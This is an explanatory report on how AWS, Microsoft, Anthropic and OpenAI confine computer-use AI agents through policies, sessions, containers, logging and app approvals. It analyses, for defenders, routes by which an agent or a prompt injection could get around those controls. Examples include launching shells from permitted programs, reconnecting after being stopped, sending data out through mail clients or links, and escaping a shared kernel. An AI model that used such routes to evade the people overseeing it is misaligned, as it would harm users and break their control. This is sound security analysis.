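AWS credentials on the desktop are another source of ambient authority. An administrator can attach an IAM role to the machines, which gives applications and scripts on them temporary credentials, as described in AWS's *Using an IAM Role to Grant Permissions to Applications and Scripts*. An agent may therefore have AWS permissions from both the credentials that sign its requests from outside and the role on the machine. A strict policy on the signing credentials does not limit a forwarded tool that uses the machine's role.

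### The sample policy, line by line

For a first test, AWS recommends giving the agent's credentials a policy with two statements. The first covers the MCP server, and the second covers the service that runs the desktops.

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `"Sid": "MCP"` | A label, with no effect on access |
| `"Effect": "Allow"` | The statement grants access |
| `"Action": ["agentaccess-mcp:*"]` | All 17 actions of the MCP server: 13 for the mouse and keyboard, plus taking screenshots, starting a connection, checking it and calling forwarded tools |
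| `"Resource": "*"` | No restriction to particular desktops |
| `"Sid": "AppStream"` | A label; AppStream is the desktop service's former name |
| `"Effect": "Allow"` | The statement grants access |
| `"Action": ["appstream:CreateStreamingURL", "appstream:DescribeFleets"]` | Creating the link that opens a session, and looking up fleets |
| `"Resource": "*"` | No restriction to particular stacks or fleets |

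This is about as broad as a policy for operating the desktops can be. The asterisk after `agentaccess-mcp:` includes `CallForwardedTool`, so the identity policy no longer restricts the agent, and only the stack's switch can block forwarded tools. Amazon's sample command for creating a stack turns that switch on, along with input and vision. If a customer copies both samples, the agent can use any tool listed in the configuration file. The asterisk would also cover any action that Amazon adds to the server later.

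According to AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon WorkSpaces AgentAccess MCP Server*, the MCP server accepts only an asterisk for `Resource` in the first statement. Administrators can instead add a condition to restrict an agent to particular stacks.

AWS gives an example of such a condition in its instructions for forwarded tools. The example is narrower in that it names a single stack, but its action is again `agentaccess-mcp:*`, so a customer who used it intending to grant only forwarded tools would also grant clicks, typing and screenshots. The example also won't work as printed, because it lacks the `Effect` line that every IAM statement needs.

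The policy could be much tighter, because each basic tool has its own action. The agent could probably do the export job with only `InvokeMcp`, `CheckConnectionStatus`, `GetScreenshot`, `LeftClick`, `TypeText` and `KeyPress`, on one stack. If a separate program created the link that opens the session, the agent's credentials wouldn't need the second statement.

Such a policy would block forwarded tools and keep the agent off other stacks. It would do little to restrict the agent within the desktop, where left clicks and typing are enough to operate almost any program. IAM can allow left clicks while denying right clicks, but it can't limit what the agent clicks on, for example by allowing Export but not Delete.

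### The installed programs are part of the grant

The missing command tool matters only if the agent can't reach a program that runs code, because otherwise it can type commands there. The `type_text` tool accepts up to 10,000 characters per request, which is plenty for a script. The agent could type the script into a terminal or into Excel's editor for macros, which are small programs that can read files and start other software. Amazon offers Microsoft Office as an option for its desktop images.

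By default, the programs that an administrator specifies can start other programs on the machine, as AWS's *Application Access* explains. Amazon allows this so that, for example, a link in an application can open the browser. Even if an administrator offers only an accounting program, an agent could use it to start a more powerful one.

Hiding folders doesn't help much either. In *Appstream instance user permissions*, an older thread on Amazon's support forum, an AWS expert says that users who see only their home and temporary folders can still open the C drive by typing its name into Windows Explorer. The expert also says that the session's user can't be a local administrator, which would limit the damage from a malicious program. This restriction may not apply to every setup, because AWS's *WorkSpaces Applications Agent Release Notes* mention a bug, fixed in January 2020, that affected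 users who were administrators.

Amazon suggests using AppLocker or similar software to control which programs a user can run. An administrator can use it to block the command prompt and PowerShell for the session's user, but not for the system account or administrators, because Amazon's own desktop software needs both programs.

That software also requires several exceptions to the AppLocker rules. One of them lets everyone run the programs in the Node.js folder, which weakens the protection considerably. Microsoft's shell tool permits the same interpreter as `node`, and a rule that lets it start doesn't by itself limit what code it runs. An agent would still need a way to start Node.js with a file of its choice, perhaps through Windows Explorer or a program's Open dialog. Customers who rely on AppLocker should test whether this is possible on their image.

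The stack settings and the identity policy therefore describe only part of what an agent can do. On an image with the accounting program and few other usable programs, input and vision give the agent access to the company's books. On an image with Office and programming tools, the same settings probably also let it run commands. Anyone reviewing the agent's privileges needs the list of installed software as well as the policy.

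Agents may also be able to change that list. By November 2026, they could connect to an image builder, the virtual machine on which administrators prepare disk images, according to AWS's *Overview*. An administrator has to enable this through the command line or the programming interface. An agent connected to an image builder could presumably install programs and edit the configuration file for forwarded tools. If someone made an image from that machine, every agent on a fleet that used the image would get those programs and tools.

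### Which Windows account the agent uses

The agent's access inside the company depends on whether the desktop belongs to the company's Active Directory domain. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing Windows accounts and their permissions.

On a desktop outside the domain, the agent works under a local account called PhotonUser, which is different on each machine, according to AWS's *General Troubleshooting*. The user ID that the hosting program supplies when it opens the session is only a label (Amazon suggests `TestUser` for tests) and doesn't change the Windows account. PhotonUser isn't in the company's directory, so the agent inherits little access to file servers and internal systems.

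The drawback is that the agent has to log in to programs separately. Some programs, such as Outlook, can't keep their saved passwords between sessions under this account, even with settings persistence on. If the agent types the password itself, the model has to receive it.

Since June, agents have also been able to use domain-joined desktops, where each works as a named domain user. The hosting program can't open the session with a link and must instead present a signed statement from the company's identity provider, the system that verifies its users' identities. *Amazon WorkSpaces gains AI agent access for desktop apps* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Amazon also requires certificate-based sign-in so that agents don't directly read or use the company's domain credentials.

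The company can then manage the agent with the permissions it already uses for employees, and audit logs would show a named account instead of a generic one. But even an account created for a single job would carry any access the directory gives to all staff, which may include permissions people have forgotten.

### What Amazon records, and how to stop an agent

Amazon can keep detailed records of an agent's work, but the customer has to turn on most of the useful ones.

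| Record | What it shows | What the customer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Session events in CloudTrail, Amazon's audit log | When agents connect and when sessions end | No extra step documented |
| Tool calls in CloudTrail | Which tools the agent used | Set up logging of data events and pay extra for it |
| Metrics in CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service | Numbers of requests and errors, response times, session starts and ends | No extra step documented |
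| Screenshots | The images the agent captured | Switch on storage and supply an S3 bucket |
| Replay Session | A video made from the screenshots, a transcript and a report | Switch it on, supply a bucket and have vision enabled |

Amazon's marketing is misleading about whether CloudTrail logs an agent's tool calls. In November 2026, AWS's product page, *Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents*, stated that CloudTrail "logs every tool call". But tool calls count as data events, which CloudTrail doesn't log by default, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. A customer who relied on the product page could learn after an incident that the log shows when the agent connected but not what it did.

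The other records have gaps too. Storage keeps the screenshots the agent requested, so a long series of forwarded tool calls may leave no image. CloudTrail can record that the agent typed something or called a tool, but it probably doesn't capture what a program started by the agent does inside Windows.

In the preview, AWS also uploaded screenshots with the agent's own credentials, which needed permission to write to the bucket. An attacker who obtained those credentials could perhaps have added false images or overwritten real ones, unless the customer had protected the bucket against changes.

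An administrator can allow a person to watch a session live in a browser. `VIEW_ONLY` allows only watching, `VIEW_STOP` adds a button that immediately removes the agent's access to the session, and `DISABLED` turns off live viewing. Mitchell reports that Amazon considers `VIEW_STOP` a likely starting point for development and testing.

Amazon documents no way for the observer to take over the mouse and keyboard, which a supervisor can do on Microsoft's service. Without one, the observer can't correct a mistake or enter a password for the agent, but there is also no handover during which the agent might see someone type a recovery code.

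The stop button ends the agent's access to one session, and the agent must start a new one to resume. Under the sample policy, the hosting program can create the necessary link itself, so on a desktop that isn't joined to a domain, it may be able to reconnect without anyone's approval. To keep the agent out, an administrator also has to withdraw its AWS permissions. On a domain-joined desktop, blocking the agent's domain account should also keep it out.

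Programs the agent started may also keep running after it disconnects. When an agent disconnects normally, the desktop stays on by default until a timeout the administrator sets for the fleet. The hosting program can instead ask AWS to end the session at once, which shuts down the virtual machine. Amazon doesn't specify which of these happens after someone presses the stop button, so a script might continue to run for a while. Shutting down the machine doesn't erase home folders or saved application settings, so if the customer has enabled either, a malicious file or altered setting could reappear in the next session.

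## Windows 11: a separate account and session for the agent

An agent on one of Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud desktops has a computer to itself, but an agent on a personal PC shares the machine where its user keeps documents, reads email and stays logged in to most services. Windows 11 can run such an agent in a separate session under its own account, roughly as if another person had logged in to the same PC. Microsoft first offered this in late 2025 in a preview called agent workspace. In October 2026 it released a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers.

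This arrangement keeps the agent away from the user's screen, mouse and clipboard, and out of most personal files until the user grants access. But the agent still runs on the same copy of Windows as everything else on the PC, and it can connect to the internet freely from the agent workspace.

### What programs on one desktop can do to each other

An agent that runs as an ordinary program in the user's own session needs no special permission to operate other programs. Windows lets a program insert clicks and keystrokes into the same stream as real ones, and the target window generally can't distinguish them. A program can also take a screenshot of the whole desktop, read and replace the clipboard's contents, and use UI Automation to read the names of buttons and often the text in fields.

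The main restriction is the integrity level, a rank that Windows gives every running program. Most programs a person opens run at medium. Programs approved through User Account Control run at high, core services run at system, and browsers run their riskiest parts at low. A program can't send clicks, keystrokes or most other messages to a higher-ranked program's window, so an agent at medium can't type into a terminal running as administrator. The agent may not learn why its input failed, because the Windows function for sending input doesn't report that this rule blocked it.

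Integrity levels restrict what the agent can click more than what it can see. A screenshot taken by a medium-level program usually includes any open administrator window. The User Account Control prompt is an exception because, by default, Windows shows it on a separate desktop that ordinary programs cannot capture or click. Accessibility software can get an exemption from the input rule if it has a trusted signature and sits in a protected folder. An agent with that exemption could operate administrator windows.

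More seriously, integrity levels don't separate programs running at the same level. The browser, email program, accounting program and agent normally all run at medium, so integrity levels don't keep the agent out of the user's inbox.

A program in one Windows session can't send clicks or window messages into another, regardless of the program's privileges. Microsoft has relied on this separation since Windows Vista, which moved system services into their own session because programs on the user's desktop could attack them with window messages. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) lists the attacks that a separate agent session makes harder: injected input, data leaks between sessions, and windows that imitate trusted ones. A separate session also lets the user and the agent work without competing for one mouse.

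### The agent workspace

Microsoft announced the workspace on October 16, 2025. In November it began a gradual rollout to Windows Insiders, who test unreleased versions of Windows. The first agent to use the workspace was Copilot Actions, which operates local programs by looking at the screen, clicking, typing and scrolling.

The agent works under a standard account, which has no administrator rights, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025). The user can monitor its progress and take control at any time. Otherwise, Windows treats the agent much like a second user. For example, a person who shuts down the PC during a Copilot conversation may see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC," according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025).

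The workspace is off by default. Only an administrator can switch it on, which enables it for every user of the PC. Companies can manage it with their usual tools, such as Intune, and can set more permissive policies for groups such as developers (Microsoft, 2025).

Inside the workspace, the agent can open any program installed for all users. These normally include PowerShell, which comes with Windows, so the agent can probably run commands too, though only with the rights of its own account. Microsoft suggests limiting the agent's access by installing programs for particular users or only for the agent. That would work for an accounting program, but an administrator who wanted to keep the agent from using PowerShell would need a policy that blocks it.

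Agents can also use connectors, which are MCP servers that give them access to Windows programs and system tools. Since December 2025, connectors listed in Windows' own registry of such servers have run in the workspace by default. Microsoft's instructions for connector developers spell out what the separate account and session change:

| A connector in the agent's session can't directly reach | It can |
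|---|---|
| The user's files, unless the user agrees | Read and write the agent's own files |
| The user's settings, registry entries and credentials | Read and write the agent's own registry entries |
| The programs and windows the user has open | Run programs in the agent's session |
| The user's session, to run programs that change it | Connect to the internet |

The agent presumably faces the same limits, since it uses the same kind of account and session. For the monthly export, it could start the accounting program but wouldn't find the user's saved login or settings. Someone would have to give it its own login, which could have fewer rights in the program than the user's.

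Windows can confine a connector to the agent's session if the developer packaged it as a standard Windows app, but not if it comes as an MCP bundle, another common format. To use a bundle, the user has to turn on the "Reduce protections for agent connectors" setting, which Microsoft provides for testing. The bundle then runs with more access and without the barriers of a separate account and session.

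### One answer for six folders

Many tasks require the agent to open the user's documents, so Windows can give the agent's account read and write access to six personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. An agent with this access can also change or delete files in these folders.

In the first design, turning on the workspace apparently gave agents access to these folders. Microsoft wrote in October 2025 that Copilot Actions would have access to a limited set of folders, such as Documents and Desktop, and would need the user's authorization only for data elsewhere. The only way to block this access listed on the support page was to turn off the whole feature. On the same page, Microsoft warned that agents may hallucinate and that prompt injections could make them leak data or install malware. In November, the news site Windows Latest criticized Microsoft for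 wanting to give agents access to people's files while admitting that the agents could misbehave.

On December 5, 2025, after Windows Latest had asked for a statement, Microsoft updated the support page. From preview build 26100.7344, Windows asks for consent before an agent first gets into the folders, and each agent has a settings page with three options:

- **Allow always:** the agent can use the folders whenever it needs them.
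- **Ask every time:** Windows asks the user whenever the agent needs access.
- **Never allow:** Windows refuses the agent's requests.

The update appears to have changed the rule, because Microsoft's October post required authorization only outside these folders. Windows Latest presents the update partly as a clarification of vague documentation.

The user still has to make one choice for all six folders and, as Windows Latest points out, can't give an agent access to Documents but not Pictures. If the Reports folder is inside Documents, an agent that needs to save one file there also gets access to the user's photos, downloads and everything on the desktop. The user could instead put Reports outside the personal folders and share it with the agent's account, as they might with a family member's account on the same PC. Microsoft mentions this kind of sharing, but it takes more effort than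 clicking a button in a prompt.

Windows records the user's consent for the host app, the program the user deals with directly, and every connector that app uses then gets the same access. If the user consents so that one connector can sort photos, another developer's connector used by the same app can also read the user's tax returns.

Agent accounts can open any folder that is open to all authenticated users, such as the public profile, without the user's consent. On a standard Windows installation, this usually includes folders that someone has created directly on the C drive. If a small firm keeps its books in `C:\Accounts`, the agent may be able to open them even under "never allow".

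### Four kinds of container

The workspace uses the same setup for every agent, while Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) lets developers choose among several kinds of isolation and write rules for each task. Microsoft announced an early preview of MXC in June 2026 and made it generally available on October 7.

A developer lists the files and network destinations the agent needs, either in a configuration file or, as InfoQ (2026) describes, through a programming library. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent that has to update a website. The agent may read and write the site's code but may only read the production server's configuration. If it tries to change the configuration because that would be the fastest way to finish, the container should block the change. The rules stay outside the container, so code inside it can't grant itself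 more access.

MXC then translates the rules into the controls that the chosen container supports, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. The same rule can therefore be stricter in one container than in another.

| Container | Files | Network | Clipboard, screen and input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process container | Folders the developer lists, as read-only or read-write | Destinations the rules allow, with gaps on Windows as of August | No separate desktop; rules control access to the clipboard, the display and windows |
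| Session container | What the agent's own account may open, plus any file rules | Depends on which rules the container can enforce | Own desktop and clipboard; input separate from the user's |
| Linux container | A Linux file system, with access to Windows files through a sharing protocol | Through programs that run in the Windows user's context | Intended for Linux tools, so of little use for clicking through Windows programs |
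| Small virtual machine (experimental) | A lightweight system image of its own | Depends on the rules and on how the machine is connected | Intended mainly for running risky code, not for desktop work |

Process containers are the lightest form of isolation. On Windows they build on AppContainer, an older sandbox that runs programs at low integrity, so code inside one can't send clicks to the user's ordinary windows. They suit coding agents, which run small programs so often that starting a new session for each would take too long. GitHub Copilot's command-line tool adopted them during the preview. They would help with the export job only if the accounting program had a command-line export, because the contained code couldn't operate the program's window.

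In the August version of the documentation, Microsoft said that Windows did not yet support rules that allow or block outgoing traffic, filter it by host, or deny access to particular folders. The sample code still included a line that turned outgoing traffic off, which developers couldn't assume would work on a Windows PC. Microsoft also acknowledged that the generated rules were sometimes too permissive, and warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently." The October announcement describes MXC as enforcing both file and network rules, but developers who depend on a particular rule should still test it on their version of Windows.

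Linux containers run through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), the part of Windows that runs Linux programs. They became generally available as a separate feature in September. Help Net Security's *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (2026) reports that administrators can switch them off or restrict which servers developers download container images from. Defender can also monitor the containers' files, processes and connections. Restricting the download servers does not limit what an agent later runs inside a container.

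According to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft gibt WSL Containers für Windows frei*, network traffic from these containers passes through processes in the Windows user's context, which makes the containers work better with company VPNs and firewalls. An agent in such a container can therefore probably reach any internal system that the user's VPN gives access to, unless another rule blocks it.

Microsoft intends small virtual machines for agents that might break out of the other containers. In its June post, the company cited research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. The hypervisor separates each small machine from the rest of the PC, and a stripped-down system image lets it use fewer resources than a full virtual machine. Microsoft suggests using these machines for sensitive data and untrusted external code.

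None of this protects a user whose agent doesn't use MXC. Clubic, a French technology site, stresses that the protection depends on whether each app's developer adds it and which of the agent's tasks the app runs in a container. By October, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw were among the products that supported MXC, and Microsoft expected Claude Code to follow. In the GitHub Copilot app, the user still has to select "Sandbox new sessions" for a project.

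Even with a supported product, the agent itself may run outside a container. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's own session and sends only its tool calls and code to containers. Any tool the developer leaves outside the containers keeps the user's full access. Administrators can't yet set their own limits on process containers, but Clubic reports that Intune will soon let companies do so, regardless of the rules the developer chose. Until then, the limits depend largely on the company that made the agent.

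### Session containers now have a desktop

The session container is the most relevant of the four for a computer-use agent, but its first version was of little use to one. In June, Microsoft recommended session isolation for work that needs a desktop, but said the initial release would support only non-interactive sessions. An agent could run background jobs in such a session but presumably couldn't click through an accounting program. In August, session containers were still experimental and required a test build of Windows.

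By October this had apparently changed. Clubic says session containers have their own graphical environment, where agents can use programs without disturbing the user. IlSoftware.it recommends them for agents that have to use a graphical interface. They also no longer require a test build, but they need a slightly newer update than process containers do (26100.9550 instead of 26100.9278 on Windows 11 24H2). A PC may therefore support process containers but not session containers.

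Both articles describe Microsoft's release, but a company should still test its own software before relying on the separate session. Programs can behave differently there, especially if they store their license or settings under one user's account.

### Enforcing, learning and permissive modes

Someone who writes rules for an agent rarely knows in advance every file that the work requires. Even a small script may need a library in one folder, a temporary file in another and a server that its author forgot about. MXC has three modes for finding out, which Clubic explains as follows:

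| Mode | An operation outside the rules | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing | Blocked | No report mentioned |
| Learning | Blocked | A report of the refused attempts |
| Permissive | Allowed, unless another Windows protection stops it | A report of the operations that the rules would have blocked |

Learning is the safer way to adjust the rules, but it can be slow. If a program stops at the first file it can't open, the report shows only that file, and the developer has to add it and run the program again to find the next one. A permissive run can show everything at once, because the program continues to the end.

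MXC offers no protection while permissive mode is on. If the agent reads a web page containing a prompt injection during that run, it may carry out the attacker's instructions, and the report would record those actions alongside the legitimate ones. A developer who then approved every entry would create rules that allow the attack. Permissive mode makes sense for a known program with harmless test data, and a person should review the results before using them.

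The reports work only for process containers on Windows. The export job needs the accounting program's window and therefore a session container, so someone would have to find the narrowest access for it another way. One option is to start with an account that can open only the program and the Reports folder, and add permissions when something fails.

### How a session compares with a virtual machine

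Microsoft claims that for common operations the agent workspace is more efficient than a full virtual machine such as Windows Sandbox, while still isolating the agent. Windows Sandbox is a temporary Windows desktop that runs in a virtual machine on the same PC and disappears when the user closes it. Microsoft gives no measurements, but the efficiency claim is plausible because a session doesn't have to start a second copy of Windows, and its memory and processor use varies with the agent's activity.

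The second half depends on what the agent might attack.

| | Agent in a separate session | Agent in a virtual machine on the same PC |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop, mouse and keyboard | Separate from the user's | Separate from the user's |
| Clipboard | Separate | Separate if sharing is off; Windows Sandbox shares it by default |
| Personal files | Closed until the user opens the six folders or shares others | Closed until someone connects a folder |
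| Installed programs | Shared, if installed for all users | Its own |
| Windows kernel and system services | Shared | Its own, behind the hypervisor |
| Network | The PC's own connection | Usually a virtual connection that leads through the PC's |

A separate session offers real protection against an agent that misunderstands its task or follows an injected instruction to look through the user's windows. Microsoft says it will defend the security boundaries the workspace relies on under its servicing criteria, which is a firmer commitment than it makes for User Account Control.

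The weak point is the kernel, which the agent's session shares with the user's. An attacker who gets the agent to run a malicious program can look for a flaw in the kernel, a driver or a system service, and a successful attack would give the program control of the whole PC, including the user's session. Microsoft patches such flaws in most months. If the agent ran in a virtual machine, the same attack would give the attacker control of only that machine. To reach the user's files, the attacker would need a second flaw, in the hypervisor or in something the virtual machine shares with the PC.

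Sessions on one PC also share its internal network connections. Developers often run databases or test servers that accept connections only from the same machine, and many require no password. A program in the agent's session could probably connect to them, even though it can't see the windows of the programs that started them.

A session with its own account, a login with limited access to the books, and one shared folder would be reasonable protection for the export job. An agent that opens unknown email attachments or runs code from strangers needs a virtual machine. Windows Sandbox can provide one with a full desktop, preferably with clipboard sharing turned off, while a cloud PC moves the agent off the user's computer.

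## Claude and Codex on a personal computer: system permissions and app approvals

Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex can also operate a personal computer, where they work in the user's own session and account, in programs where the user is already logged in. Their main limits are two kinds of consent. On a Mac, the user first grants the product system permissions to see and control the screen, then approves the programs the agent may use. macOS enforces the system permissions, but they cover nearly everything on the computer. The app approvals are much more specific, but only Anthropic's or OpenAI's own software enforces them.

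Anthropic released Claude's computer use feature on March 23, 2026 (Anthropic, *Put Claude to work on your computer*, 2026). It is available in Claude Code, a coding agent, and Claude Cowork, a product for office work. By late 2026 it ran on macOS and Windows, but it was still in beta for individual subscribers and unavailable to companies on Team and Enterprise plans (Anthropic, *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*). OpenAI's Codex could at first operate only Macs, then Windows PCs as well by the end of May (Vaughan, *Codex Computer Use on Windows*, 2026). By August, OpenAI also offered computer use as a plugin in the ChatGPT desktop app (OpenAI, *Using your computer and browser*).

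### Two switches for the whole Mac

Both products need two macOS permissions, Accessibility and Screen Recording. Accessibility exists mainly for assistive software such as screen readers, which have to read and operate other programs for the user.

| Permission | What it lets a program do | What Claude and Codex use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Read the accessibility tree of any open program, press its buttons, send clicks and keystrokes | Both click and type; Codex also reads the tree |
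| Screen Recording | Take images of the screen and of other programs' windows | Both look at the programs they operate |

The Accessibility permission therefore covers both controlling input and reading the interface, so a user can't let an agent read the names of buttons without also letting it press them. Claude's documentation describes only clicking, typing and scrolling, but the permission would also let Anthropic's software read the accessibility tree.

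The user also can't limit either macOS permission to one program. For the monthly export from the accounting program, an agent needs to see and click only that program's window, but the permissions also let it see and click in the user's email, messages and password manager. Both permissions stay in force after the task ends, until someone turns them off.

An app with both permissions can do almost anything on the computer, but neither permission gives it an administrator's password. *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state*, from heise online, slightly overstates this access when it says such an app can in principle do anything.

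With Claude Code, the permissions can be broader still. When it runs in a terminal window, as it often does, the user grants the permissions to the terminal program. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* advises users whose permission prompt keeps returning to check that their terminal app is on the Screen Recording list. Other commands started in that terminal, including the shell commands Claude runs, probably get the same access. macOS comes with command-line programs that take screenshots and control other apps, so a shell command could click in an app the user never approved, unless the rules for Claude's shell commands prevent it.

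Windows has no equivalent of these two switches. According to Anthropic, computer use works there as soon as the user turns it on in Claude's settings. Windows normally lets programs with the same privilege level click in each other's windows, so the app approvals have to provide almost all the protection.

### How Claude asks for an app

Claude first looks for a connector to the service, then considers a shell command or its browser tools, and controls the screen with the mouse and keyboard only if none of these fits. Screen control is off until the user enables it.

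The first time Claude needs a program, the user sees a prompt to allow or refuse access. In Claude Code, the prompt also shows any extra access Claude is requesting, such as to the clipboard, and how many other programs Claude will hide. Approvals last for the current session, except in coding sessions that the user starts from a phone through Dispatch, where they expire after 30 minutes.

An approval doesn't always give Claude full use of the program. Anthropic sorts programs into three tiers, which the user can't change:

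| Tier | Programs | What Claude may do | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| View only | Browsers, trading platforms | See them in screenshots | Reading whatever page or portfolio is on display |
| Click only | Terminals, code editors | Click and scroll, but not type or use keyboard shortcuts | Reading output and pressing buttons, such as one that runs a program |
| Full control | Everything else | Click, type, drag and use keyboard shortcuts | Almost anything the program can do for the user |

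The tiers depend on the type of program, not how sensitive its contents are. According to the table, Claude gets full control of an email program, a medical records program or a calculator once the user approves it. Anthropic advises people not to approve banking, healthcare or government apps, and users of the desktop app can list programs that Claude must refuse to use, without asking for approval. According to Anthropic's undated documentation, that list wasn't yet available in the terminal version.

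Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about trading platforms. The Claude Code documentation puts them in the view-only tier, while the Cowork help page describes some investment and cryptocurrency apps as blocked by default. The two products may differ, or one page may be out of date. Someone who keeps a trading app on the same computer can avoid relying on either page by adding the app to the refusal list.

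The view-only rule for browsers pushes Claude toward a browser built into the desktop app or an extension for the user's own Chrome. *Inside Claude Cowork*, Pluto Security's teardown of the desktop app, reports that the extension can run JavaScript in any page the agent has open. The agent's tabs are grouped separately but share cookies with the user's tabs, so Claude can use the extension to act on websites where the user is logged in. Different checks apply to these actions than to mouse control.

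In the terminal version, users see an extra warning before approving three kinds of program. For terminals and code editors, the warning is "Equivalent to shell access." Users are also warned that Finder, the Mac's file manager, can read or write any file, and that System Settings can change system settings. Anthropic doesn't block these programs. The user also has to approve Finder before Claude can click the desktop or the Dock, the bar of program icons.

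For the export job, the user would approve only the accounting program, which Claude could then fully control. That approval includes the program's Save dialog, which normally gives access to many folders besides Reports. Claude could probably browse file names there or overwrite an old report without requesting approval for Finder. It could also change or delete accounting entries.

### What Claude can see

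When Claude Code takes control of the screen, it hides the other visible programs until Claude finishes its turn. This reduces accidental exposure and keeps Claude from clicking in the wrong window. The hidden programs are still running, however, and macOS would still let Claude Code capture or operate them.

Claude Code keeps its terminal visible so the user can follow the work, but leaves it out of screenshots. Otherwise, session text such as a permission prompt could return to the model as an image and influence its next step.

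The user can press Esc at any time to stop Claude. Claude Code consumes that key press, so an attacker's instructions can't use Esc to dismiss a dialog box in another program. Only one session can control the computer at a time.

On macOS 15 or later, Claude in Cowork now works in background windows by default, without taking over the pointer or keyboard, and generally waits while the user is typing. It asks once per session before it takes over the full screen. Users who prefer the older behavior can choose the "Full control" setting, which is unrelated to the tier of the same name. Background work is more convenient, but a user busy in another window is less likely to notice a wrong click.

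Screenshots also leave the computer, because the model runs on Anthropic's servers. In Cowork's Auto mode, an automated reviewer examines Claude's actions in advance. It may look at the most recent image of the screen, which Anthropic may then store with its log of the review (Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*). Anthropic advises users to close sensitive files and programs before starting.

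Users don't set all the rules for screen control. Pluto Security found that Anthropic can switch computer use on or off for an individual user from its servers, and saw this happen during the research without an app update. It also found separate remote settings with names such as `screenshotFilter` and `clipboardGuard`. Anthropic can use such settings to close a security hole quickly, but a company that tested the product last month can't assume that the same rules apply today.

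### Commands in isolation, clicks on the real desktop

Cowork handles commands very differently from clicks. In the version that Pluto Security examined, the agent ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic later moved the agent's loop into an ordinary program on the computer and kept only shell commands and code in the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* says the virtual machine has its own network filter, limits on the system calls programs can make, and a separate user for each session.

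Anthropic has since moved most of this work to its own servers. For Pro and Max subscribers, new tasks run in the cloud, while tasks started on a computer before October 6, 2026 continue on that computer (Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*). Some users could still choose local sessions, but subscribers with the newest version of the app can't (Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*).

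| What Claude does | Session on the user's computer | Session in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Runs commands and code | In a Linux virtual machine with filtered network access | In a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers that can't reach the user's network |
| Reads and changes local files | In folders the user has connected, after a permission check | In the same folders, through the desktop app and after the same kind of check |
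| Controls the screen | Directly on the user's desktop | Directly on the user's desktop, through the desktop app |

The move did not change screen control in any important way. The desktop app has to be open, and Claude clicks in the same programs as before. Anthropic states that computer use has "no sandbox between Claude and your applications."

The isolation around commands was fairly strong even in the early local version. When Pluto Security had the agent try to contact an outside server from the virtual machine, the machine did not open a network connection. A separate request for a web page on a domain outside the allowed list also failed. Inside the machine, a central service ran with full administrator rights and there were no firewall rules, so the protection came from the virtual machine itself and the filters around it.

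Claude's clicks in desktop apps bypass these protections. Suppose a prompt injection causes Claude to try to send the company's ledger to an attacker. A script in the isolated environment would have to get past the network filter. But if the user has approved a mail program, Claude can attach the ledger to a message and send it through the user's normal connection, which the filter doesn't cover.

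Anthropic promises that Cowork will ask before it permanently deletes any file, whichever approval mode the user has chosen. This is simple to enforce when Claude requests a deletion through a file tool. When Claude empties the Trash with the mouse, it sends only a click at a position on the screen, so some part of the system has to recognize that the click will delete files. Anthropic doesn't explain how this works for screen control, so keeping backups is safer than relying on the promise alone.

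Training and automated checks add some protection against prompt injection, but Pluto Security reports that about 1% of attacks still succeeded in Anthropic's internal tests. Anthropic also trains Claude to avoid transferring funds, entering sensitive data and trading stocks.

### A link that opens an unapproved browser

Anthropic gives an example of how an action can escape the app approvals. Claude clicks a link in an approved email program, and the link opens in Chrome, which the user hasn't approved. The sequence probably runs like this:

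1. The user asks Claude to sort the day's email and approves the mail program.
2. Claude clicks a link in a message. Anthropic's software finds that the click lands in an approved program and lets it through.
3. The mail program passes the address to the operating system, which opens it in the default browser. Claude hasn't sent Chrome any input, so the approval check has nothing to refuse.
4. Chrome loads the page with the user's cookies, and the website may treat the visit as the user's own.
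5. Claude takes another screenshot. Anthropic can keep the Chrome window out of it, but it can't stop the link from opening.

The block on seeing Chrome is useful because Claude won't read any further instructions from the attacker in a screenshot of the page, and it can't click anything there.

Opening the page can itself do harm, though. Some links confirm a subscription, accept an invitation or start a download as soon as they load. An attacker could also use a link to steal data. An injected instruction might have Claude type a web address containing figures from the books into a draft email, wait for the mail program to turn it into a link, and click it. Chrome would then send the figures to the attacker's server as part of the address.

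Links can also open other programs, such as a video call app. Anthropic warns that Claude may indirectly affect even a denied app through an allowed one.

This happens because an app approval checks which app receives Claude's input, while programs constantly trigger actions in each other through the operating system. A better filter for clicks wouldn't change that. A network rule that blocks unknown domains would stop the data from leaving. A separate Windows session for the agent wouldn't stop the link from opening, but the browser there wouldn't have the user's logins.

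### How Codex sees and uses programs

MacStories' *OpenAI's New Codex App Has the Best 'Computer Use' Feature* explains that Codex reads the accessibility tree of any program open on the Mac, which lets it find a button by name, such as Export in an accounting program. Most rival products, including the Claude app, instead combine screen recording with AppleScript, the Mac's own language for controlling programs.

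On a Mac, Codex has its own cursor and can work while the user does something else, and several agents can run at once (OpenAI's *Codex for almost everything*). On Windows, it takes over the pointer and the foreground, so the user and the agent can't use the same session at the same time.

According to OpenAI's documentation as of May 2026, Codex asks before it uses each program, and it can see and act only in programs the user has allowed. If the user chooses "Always allow," an option Claude's prompt doesn't offer, Codex can use that program in future tasks without asking. This saves the user from repeated prompts, which people tend to approve without reading. But an approval that made sense for one harmless task also applies to a later task that involves a stranger's document. Users can review the always-allowed programs in the settings and remove any of them.

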